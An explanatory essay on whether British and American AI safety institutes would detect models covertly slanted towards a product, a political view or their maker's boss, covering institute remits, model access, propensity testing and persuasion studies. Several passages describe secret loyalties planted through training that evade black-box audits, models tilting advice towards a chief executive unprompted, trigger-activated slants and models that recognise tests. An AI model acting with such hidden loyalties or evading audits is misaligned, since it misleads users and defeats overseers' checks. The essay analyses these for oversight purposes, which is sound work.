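# Would AI Safety Institutes Catch a Model Slanted Towards a Product, a Political View or Its Maker's Boss?

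## What the institutes test for, and three kinds of slant

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain founded the first in November 2023, after an international summit at Bletchley Park. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (OECD, 2026) describes it as the model for later bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The British body, which has called itself the AI Security Institute since early 2025, says that ten such bodies, including Kenya's and the European Union's, now belong to an international network (AI Security Institute, 2026). The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name follows an executive order of September 2026. *What's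 In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that for now the two terms mean the same thing.

The British and American institutes have a catastrophic-risk mandate, which centres on rare and very large harms from biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, and loss of control over AI. Would they notice a model that quietly favours a product, a political view or its maker's boss, and should their governments tell them to look?

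Three invented cases give an idea of the problem.

Suppose a company makes both phones and an AI assistant. A woman asks the assistant which phone to buy for her father, who has poor eyesight. The assistant suggests three and puts the company's own phone first. It also puts that phone first for students and for keen photographers, even where most reviewers prefer a rival. Each of these answers is defensible on its own.

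A voter asks another company's assistant whether her city should bring in rent control. The reply looks balanced, with two paragraphs for each side, but it gives figures from the studies on one side and adds caveats to those on the other. This happens however she words the question.

A journalist asks a third assistant to summarise the lawsuits against several technology executives. The assistant covers each executive thoroughly except the chief executive of the company that built it, whose lawsuits it gives only one sentence about unproven allegations.

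All three assistants might refuse to help with a nerve agent and pass every test for dangerous hacking skills. Their fault is a covert slant, which means that a model's answers consistently favour a product, view or person and nobody has told the users. The journalist's assistant may also have a secret loyalty, which is an undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one particular person, company or state, called the model's principal. The terms come from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026), which gives an executive at an AI company as one example of a principal.

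### How an institute gets hold of a model

Institutes want to test models before their public release. In most countries, these pre-deployment tests depend on voluntary agreements with developers. NIST announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It reported that its institute had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

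*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a presidential order of June 2026, added a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. The framework covers only models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so a badly slanted assistant with modest hacking skills would fall outside it.

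Britain's access is less secure because the leading developers are foreign. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the British institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. They write that the White House reportedly asked American developers in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. The Indian Express notes in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, although the institute wrote in September that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he was confident of future access, but NDTV Profit, in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*,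 also quotes his warning to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". If a developer refuses access, no rule obliges anyone to tell Parliament or the public, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of how well current AI governance works under strain.

After testing a model, an institute can usually only advise. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) records that the first institutes cannot order a pause or impose a sanction. This limit is not unique to Britain and America. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found an institute or an equivalent in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, and none of these bodies had enforcement powers. In the EU, however, the European Commission, which houses the AI Office, has had powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

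An institute's weak powers may matter less for a covert slant than for a bioweapon risk, because publishing the finding exposes the slant and so achieves part of what a ban would. But the institute has to be free to publish. The June order, for example, makes the American government's early access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

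A capability test measures what a model can do when somebody asks or pushes it, such as find a flaw in a bank's software or plan the synthesis of a toxin. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do unprompted, in ordinary use. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes this distinction in similar terms. A slant is a propensity, so an institute can study the matching capability at length without finding the slant.

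*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run by researchers at the British institute and elsewhere. They compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, and offered the experts £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, apparently because they could deploy more information faster. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it.

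This carefully measures how persuasive a model can be. But an institute could know exactly how far a model can move a voter on rent control without knowing which side the model favours when the voter asks an open question. A weak persuader with a steady lean and enough users might shift more opinions than a strong persuader with no lean.

Measuring a propensity also takes different mathematics. Testers often borrow a model from school examinations, item response theory, in which a test-taker has an ability θ and a question has a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the probability of a right answer is

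P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

so that more ability always helps. Propensities don't behave like this, because too much of a tendency can spoil an answer as surely as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), therefore give each task a lower and an upper bound, b_l and b_u, and treat success as likely when the model's propensity θ falls between the two. Take the phone buyer. If zero stands for indifference to who made the phone, good advice sits in a narrow band around zero. An assistant that favours its maker falls outside the band on one side, and an assistant whose developer has overcorrected, so that it runs its maker's phones down, falls outside on the other.

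Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried this on four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently on the tasks, and their differences in propensity predicted how their performance differed. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models access to dangerous tools and tested whether they would use them under pressure. A model's general capability was largely unrelated to how safely it behaved. High scores on capability tests are therefore poor evidence of how a model tends to behave.

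Propensity tests detect only the tendencies they were designed to measure, so a test for misuse of dangerous tools will miss a preference for the maker's phones.

### What the tester can see

With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read answers, roughly as a customer does, but more systematically and with more time. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's internal workings and sometimes its training data.

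Black-box access is enough to detect some slants. A tester can ask the rent-control question in fifty wordings, or swap the names of the executives in the journalist's request and check whether the model plays down one executive's lawsuits. Black-box testing is weaker against a deliberately hidden loyalty. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train openly downloadable models to have secret loyalties that black-box audits fail to catch. With white-box access, a tester can also look inside the model for signs that it gives one person or company special weight when deciding what to do. But the same team acknowledges in *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, a post about the paper, that it may be hard to tell a loyalty from ordinary knowledge about a famous person.

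The version an institute receives may also differ from the one the public uses. According to NIST, developers frequently supply models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for learning what a model could do for a weapons-maker, but it is a poor guide to what the phone buyer will see, because a company can add a slant late, through the finished product's standing instructions or the shopping results fed into it. An institute that tests only the bare model before launch could miss a slant added in either way.

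### Disclosed or covert, deliberate or accidental, constant or rare

Many slants are open and harmless. A clearly labelled supermarket assistant that recommends the supermarket's own pasta surprises nobody. Kwon and colleagues make a similar distinction for loyalties: if a developer writes a directive into its model spec, the document describing how a model should behave, then critics, customers and regulators can all object to it, though disclosure doesn't make a slant fair. Institutes can add most where users cannot see the slant for themselves.

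Covert slants can be accidental. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models over 5,757 trials, asking them to recommend investments for a fictional company that had to spend money now for a return later. The models tilted their advice towards the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, though nobody had told them to. That executive had no part in building the models, so the experiment is not evidence that models protect their makers' bosses, but it suggests that a model can favour a boss simply because it reports to them.

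In their post, Kwon and colleagues use "secret loyalty" only for loyalties that someone caused on purpose. Intent matters a great deal for blame and for whether the developer will fix the fault when it hears of it. It matters less for detection, because testers see a model's answers, and deliberate and accidental slants can produce the same ones. The wider sense of the term, which includes accidental loyalties, is therefore more useful here.

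How often a slant appears matters more to the tester than either of these. Suppose rival assistants put a certain phone first in 30 per cent of their answers, and its maker's assistant does so in 45 per cent. If a tester asked each assistant 200 questions, a gap that size would be very unlikely to be chance, though the tester would still have to rule out innocent explanations. Now suppose the slant appears in one conversation out of 100,000, say when a user mentions a particular merger. A tester who sends a thousand random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it even once. Kwon and colleagues describe loyalties triggered by a password or some other narrow signal, and others where the model assesses every conversation for a chance to help its principal. They separately ask whether the model, once the loyalty is active, produces one fixed output or chooses whatever would serve the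 principal best. A tester who knows which fixed output to expect can search for it, but has no such help when the model chooses for itself.

### Four questions for every case

Whether an institute could deal with a particular slant comes down to four things.

1. Mandate: does the institute's remit cover the slant at all? The British remit leaves bias out, and the American one mentions covert behaviour only in adversaries' systems.

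2. Method: would the institute's tests find the slant? This depends on whether the institute runs propensity tests, which version of the model it receives, and how rarely the slant appears.

3. Authority: has the institute the authority to judge what it finds? Legal power is part of this, but so is an agreed standard. The journalist's case has a fairly good one, since the assistant should treat its maker's chief executive as it treats other executives. For rent control there is no agreed neutral answer to measure from, and a government body that announces one is taking a political position.

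4. Standing: what would the judgment do to the institute's reputation and its access? *Signals in the Noise* warns that closeness to developers, which the institutes need in order to see models, also brings a risk of capture by the industry. The risk is sharpest in the case of the boss. An institute that reports a model's loyalty to a chief executive will soon have to ask that same chief executive for the next model.

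## The UK institute: bias excluded, persuasion studied

When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the British institute in 2023, bias was part of its job. He said it would explore risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" up to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. That range would have included an assistant that quietly argued against rent control. The journalist Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that Sunak also asked the institute to look at whether AI could manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases in transport and emergency services. The institute invited grant applications on these subjects.

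### The change of February 2025

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He also gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

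Kyle's written statement of the same day, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), is milder. He said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", and that the new name better reflected the priorities its staff had always had. This suggests that only the name had changed, whereas the letter implied a change of remit.

In both documents Kyle said that his department was dealing with bias and free speech elsewhere, and he named two programmes. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. The department's work on AI assurance aims to make sure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither is obviously suited to catching a covert slant. Discrimination means treating groups of people differently, as when a recruitment tool marks down women, but a shopping assistant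 that ranks its maker's phone first may do so for everybody. Kyle did not say that either programme would test chatbots, and his descriptions of them do not mention free speech.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan to deal with such harms. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer when his article came out.

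The fact-checking charity Full Fact raised an objection more relevant to covert slants. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, argued that if the government stops looking at what data goes into AI models, it leaves the most powerful internet platforms to decide. He told the technology news site UKTN that it was "simply incorrect" to treat transparency and bias as anything other than central to safe AI.

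The department told UKTN that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, said that it had focused on security from the start. Security may well have come first, but Sunak named bias at the launch and the institute offered grants for work on it, so the department's reply is true only in the narrow sense that bias was never the top priority. Since 2025, a researcher at the institute who wanted to test chatbots for political lean would have to justify the work despite the technology secretary's words, whereas before then they could have cited Sunak's in support.

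Meyer saw the change as part of a British effort to align with the Trump administration. That same week, both governments had declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. The British government also announced a partnership with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to explore using AI in public services. A government that hopes to run public services on a company's models has one more reason not to embarrass that company, though the partnership does not directly affect the institute's tests.

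Kyle's wording plainly discourages tests for political lean, but it neither includes nor excludes favouritism towards a product. A secret loyalty might fall inside the new remit, because Kyle also warned that risks could come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. A model that secretly served a foreign company or state while working for a British ministry would be a security problem on almost any definition. That case would be harder to make for a model that only plays down its chief executive's lawsuits.

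### How far a model can move people when told what to argue

The institute's researchers continued to study politics after the renaming. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they and university colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*).

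Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with a model, and then rated the statement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and gave it one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or supplying facts and evidence. They measured the size of the effect by comparing these participants with a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

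When the researchers told the models only to be as persuasive as they could, the models moved people's views by 8.3 points on average. Telling them to supply facts and evidence raised this to 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have feared most, added less than one point. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

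The most important finding for anyone worried about covert slants concerns post-training, the stage when a developer shapes the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive. A developer's update can therefore change how strongly an assistant sways people, even if the assistant keeps the same name.

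The researchers also showed how to do this on purpose. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn the persuading model drafted at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model that anybody can download from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A company could use a similar method to make its assistant better at recommending its own phones, by training the reward model to predict sales instead of changes of opinion.

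*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a 2026 study, compared the persuasiveness of AI systems and people. Over 18,978 conversations, the AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than members of the public did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite debaters. Of the participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person.

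The effect extended to donations. The researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

But when the researchers went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new donation. One conversation therefore does little lasting harm. People talk to their assistants repeatedly, though, and nobody yet knows whether further conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

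The same study gives a reason not to rely on users to report a slant. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their conversation partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect). If people miss false claims, they will probably also miss it when true claims are chosen to favour one side.

### Why these experiments do not show which side a model favours

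In both studies, people chose which side the AI argued. The elite debaters voted on the policy positions they expected to argue best, and the AI systems then had to argue for the same positions. A model with a strong preference would therefore have had no opportunity to show it.

Some simple algebra makes the gap clear. Let s be the number of points by which a model can move somebody when it argues for a policy. Let d be the side that it takes when nobody has given it one: +1 if it always argues for the policy, −1 if it always argues against, and 0 if it favours neither. As a first approximation, an ordinary conversation moves the user by

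shift = d × s

The institute's researchers set d to 1 and measured s. Their experiments would give the same score to any two models with an s of 12, even if one had a d of 0 and so no average effect on its users, while the other had a d of −0.25 and moved its users 3 points against the policy on average.

The researchers acknowledge the problem in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which warns that AI companies could tilt a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The institute could check for this with the equipment it already has, by asking each model to argue both sides of every issue and comparing how often it refuses and how far it shifts people's views in each direction. This test would catch a model that argues badly for one side, but it would miss one that argues both sides well on request and favours one of them in ordinary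 use.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to ordinary use in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. Three of the four researchers have posts at the institute. They asked 2,939 people to write paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from AI, and 11,091 others to read the results without knowing which had involved AI. When writers had AI help, readers judged them more opinionated, more competent and more positive, and took them to be from more privileged groups. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. Another 8,798 readers found AI writing more persuasive when the AI had distorted more.

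These results concern how a writer comes across, not which party, product or person a model favours. The AI Security Institute's work on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, doesn't measure that either. Models are sycophantic without being asked, so this work, published in April 2026, shows that the institute does study default behaviour when it thinks the behaviour important enough. But unlike a sycophantic assistant, which goes along with whatever its user already believes, a slanted one favours what its maker prefers, whoever the user is.

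### What happens to people who use a slanted model

The best direct evidence on slanted models comes from universities. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and told them only that they would be working with AI language models. Each participant got one of three versions of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was a neutral control.

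In one task the participants played a city mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then submitted a final version. Democrats who had the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who had the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. The participants sent only five messages on average.

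In the other task, participants asked the model about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most began by asking what the topic was, as they might with a search engine. On topics that conservatives tend to support, the odds of a Democrat's opinion moving further in the conservative direction were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one.

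Of the participants given a slanted model, 54 per cent noticed its bias, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing protected them. They caution that the groups were small and that they could not randomly assign people to notice a bias, so they may have missed a modest protective effect. Still, an institute should not assume that a slant is harmless because attentive users can spot it.

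The three versions used much the same persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority, but they emphasised different things. The conservative version talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one about fairness and vulnerable residents. A tester who searched the transcripts for manipulative tricks would have found little difference between the slanted versions and the neutral one.

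The neutral version refused to take a position on 76 per cent of the questions in a standard political quiz, yet it moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people have no firm party line on such obscure topics. This makes a government tester's job harder, because a model can change people's opinions even when it declines to give its own.

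GPT-3.5 is now very old, and 299 people is a small sample. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with much newer models and 1,523 Americans. Each participant considered proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, the researchers picked the models that leaned furthest left or right. They told some of these models to argue their side and others only to stay on topic and behave naturally.

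The models told to argue a side moved people by more than 10 percentage points relative to the models left to behave naturally. The latter had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had said in advance would matter.

This is good news about accidental lean, and it means that the formula above is too simple. If the shift were always d × s, models with a clear natural lean should have moved people at least a little. Perhaps a model that nobody has told to persuade mostly gives balanced information, whatever it would answer in a survey. But an earlier experiment, *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), found that neutral American voters shifted more when a model's replies leaned more towards Joe Biden. That result is a correlation, and the paper acknowledges that it could not identify which of the models' characteristics caused the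 shift. Aldahoul and colleagues provide stronger evidence about the effect of a slant, because they compared the same models with and without an instruction, assigned at random. However, they studied only single conversations, so their result doesn't show what a mild lean might do over a year of daily use.

The British institute should therefore worry more about deliberate slants than accidental ones. In both university experiments, though, the slant was in the instructions given to the models, so testing the models without those instructions would have missed it.

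### Measuring a lean without deciding what is neutral

Aldahoul and colleagues also measured which way released models lean, which the institute's experiments did not do. They took the opening questions from 1,019 real political conversations with older versions of ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other models then labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral without being told its source. Every newer model gave more liberal answers than conservative ones. The gap ranged from 7 percentage points for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 23.5 for Mistral Large 3.

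An average like this can hide a model's leans on individual issues. Grok was often liberal on criminal justice and the economy and often conservative on war and surveillance, so it gave fewer neutral answers than any of the other four newer models except Mistral's. Its average was still nearest the middle, and a tester who published only one score per company would have called it the most balanced of the five. The judges were also unreliable. They were three language models that may have had leans of their own, and all three agreed on only about half to two-thirds of the answers.

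The researchers avoid the word "bias" because it implies a distance from neutrality, and political scientists have no agreed definition of neutrality. Instead, they place models on the same scale as real people. In one test, they gave 43 models the policy questions from a large American survey of voters. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

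They also traced where the lean came from in three families of models. All three were near the political centre before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and close to strong Democrats afterwards. The lean therefore arrived during a stage that the developer controls, though this does not show that anybody intended it. The institute would have a much better chance of finding out how a slant got in if it could compare a model before and after that stage than if it saw only the finished assistant.

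### What the institute's research agenda covers

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* is the fullest public account of what the institute looks for. The trade association techUK (2025) dates it to May 2025, and in June 2026 the institute's website still described it as the most recent. It covers six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence.

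None of the tests in the agenda looks for an undisclosed slant in a released model, or for a model's loyalty to its developer or its developer's boss. The institute says "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives", so it may do such work in private, but there is no public sign of it.

The area called human influence comes closest. One of its three main concerns is "imperceptible influence", which the institute explains as subtle and unconscious manipulation by AI systems "for commercial or political ends". This nearly matches the phone and rent-control cases, and it puts manipulation within the British remit, as it is within the EU's. But the institute's agenda describes the subject as human vulnerability to influence, and the institute mostly studies it through laboratory experiments on people. Researchers can learn a lot about how easily a buyer gives way to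 a hidden sales pitch without checking whether the assistant on her phone is making one.

In its work on autonomous systems, the institute plans propensity tests, which are the right kind of test for catching a slanted model. But it plans to use them to look for other tendencies, such as a model protecting itself from shutdown, escaping human control or trying to cause catastrophic harm.

Several of the institute's methods would still suit a search for slants or loyalties. It wants better ways to sample very rare behaviour in autonomous systems, and rarity is the main obstacle to finding a loyalty that appears in one in 100,000 conversations. It also wants to catch models that behave well only because they have recognised a test. Its alignment team works on finding the situations that make a model turn malicious, which is similar to searching for a loyalty's trigger.

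The criminal misuse team already runs a test that could easily be adapted to check for product favouritism. The team writes requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, rewords them many times, sends them to a range of models and has another model grade each answer by how much real help it gives. It could replace the crimes with shopping questions and have the grader record which brand came first. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, so resources are hardly the obstacle. It tests models both before and after release, so it could examine the finished assistant with the company's standing instructions in place.

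The institute's view of who might do harm is a bigger obstacle. Its safeguards team studies how an attacker could poison a model's training data or alter the model directly to control the goals of an otherwise harmless system. Those methods could plant a secret loyalty, but the agenda classes them as attacks by third parties and treats the developer as the potential victim. Elsewhere, it describes the institute as an independent technical partner that shares its findings with developers so they can fix problems. That works well when a company would want to fix the fault, but if its chief executive had ordered the slant, the company would be among the first to learn that the institute had found it.

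### Whether a government body should judge

There is a reasonable case for keeping the institute away from judging models' political lean. It is part of a government department, under a minister who belongs to a party. In June 2026 its website listed Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. If the institute announced that a popular chatbot was unfair to rent control while the government was trying to introduce it, opposition politicians would be right to ask who had chosen the questions, even if the finding were sound. The institute could also lose some of the trust it needs for its work on weapons and hacking, along with the voluntary access to new models on which that work depends.

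Little of this applies to phones or chief executives, because a tester can compare the model's answers with rival assistants and independent reviews. The government could have excluded judgments about political opinion and still told the institute to look for hidden commercial favouritism and secret loyalties, but Kyle's letter does not make this distinction.

For political views, the institute could take a middle course and publish measurements without a verdict, as Aldahoul and colleagues do when they place models on the same scale as voters. It would not have to define neutrality, but it would still have to choose the issues, and many models would look further left on a list heavy on healthcare than on one heavy on gun control. The minister in charge would also belong to one of the parties whose voters were on the scale.

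## The US institute: testing Chinese models for state narratives

Seven months after Peter Kyle took bias out of the British institute's work, the American institute published a test of political slant. The White House had asked for the test, which measured how far AI models repeat the claims of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP).

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. It took its present name, CAISSI, after President Trump's order on "super intelligence" in September 2026. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). The institute's evaluations of Chinese models from September 2025 to July 2026 all carry the CAISI name.

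### The remit, line by line

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the institute as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial AI, and lists six tasks for it.

1. Write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards. This applies to every developer's models. A hidden loyalty is arguably a security flaw, so the guidelines could cover it, but guidelines don't test anything.

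2. Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The institute is to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Such as" leaves room for other risks, but a preference for the maker's phones is neither a capability nor a threat to the nation.

3. Assess what American and adversaries' systems can do, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and how international competition stands. American models come in by name here, but only for their capabilities.

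4. Assess security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" arising from the use of adversaries' systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden way to make a system misbehave.

5. Work with other parts of government on evaluations, including the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

6. Represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", and help to ensure that the US dominates international AI standards.

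Only the fourth task describes anything like a covert slant, and it covers only adversaries' systems. An official who suspected that an American model secretly served its maker's chief executive would have to rely on the words "such as" in the second task. As in Britain, that argument would be hard to make unless the government used the model.

Looking at adversaries' models first is reasonable, but the line between foreign and American systems is less clear than the remit assumes, because anybody can download many Chinese models and build products on them. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who did this struggled to remove the party's guidance from the models. An American company could therefore sell an assistant with a Chinese slant without knowing it, and it is unclear whether that assistant would count as an adversary's system.

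### The DeepSeek test

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an evaluation of the capabilities of leading Chinese models and their alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*. The institute began with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models had become very popular that year.

It published the results on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the institute compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Most of the work concerned capability, cost and security. For example, when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

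For the political part of its evaluation, the institute asked the models 190 questions in English and Chinese about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list. This is a propensity test because it measures what a model tends to say about Taiwan or Tibet.

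CAISI explained the scoring more fully in December 2025, when it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The "CCP alignment score" is the average percentage of CCP talking points that a model goes along with when it answers a question from the set. If question i comes with n_i talking points, the model's answer agrees with k_i of them, and there are N questions, that definition amounts to

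score = (100 / N) × Σ (k_i / n_i)

If a question about the Tiananmen Square protests comes with four party talking points and the model repeats one of them, it scores 25 for that question. Overall scores range from 0 for a model that never repeats a talking point to 100 for one that always repeats all of them.

NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" CCP narratives as the American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5 per cent for V3.1 in English and 12 per cent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. Whether these are shares of responses, as Ticong describes them, or of talking points, V3.1 usually did not repeat the narratives, even in Chinese.

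With only 190 questions, the English gap may also be partly chance. Take 2.5 per cent for the American models and treat each question as one that a model simply passes or fails, which gives the largest possible random error. The standard error of the English gap is then

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 190 + 0.025 × 0.975 / 190) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points, while the gap itself is only 2.5. In Chinese, the gap is 9.5 points and the standard error about 2.6, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The true errors are probably smaller, because answers can be partly aligned and every model faced the same questions. Still, somebody who wanted to show that V3.1 had a slant in English would do well to write more of them.

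Other researchers, using different questions, also found that DeepSeek's R1 model leaned towards the Chinese state. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test with 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news. The researchers put each question to R1 and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored the 7,200 answers with help from human annotators. A much higher proportion of R1's answers contained propaganda, though some of o3-mini-high's did too.

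### A slant that depends on the language

The Kimi evaluation used more questions and talking points, and added Spanish and Arabic. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

A few answers that repeat every talking point could produce the same score as many answers that repeat one or two, so the 26 per cent does not mean that a quarter of Kimi's answers were propaganda. CAISI also warns against comparing scores from the new and earlier sets of questions, so the result does not show that Kimi was twice as slanted as V3.1, which scored 12 per cent in Chinese on the earlier set. But the institute ran two of the older DeepSeek models on the new set, and Kimi's score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model it had tested.

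Outside analysis supports that ranking. The China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (June 2025) used data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai to call R1-0528 the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released.

A tester who questioned Kimi only in English would have been fairly reassured. Testing only in English could also miss a commercial slant. For example, a phone maker might make its assistant favour its own phones only in countries where they sell badly, and a tester in Washington who asked for advice in American English would never see it.

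### The measure disappears in 2026

CAISI left the CCP alignment score out of its next evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and compared its costs with those of an American model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, but only for its cyber capabilities.

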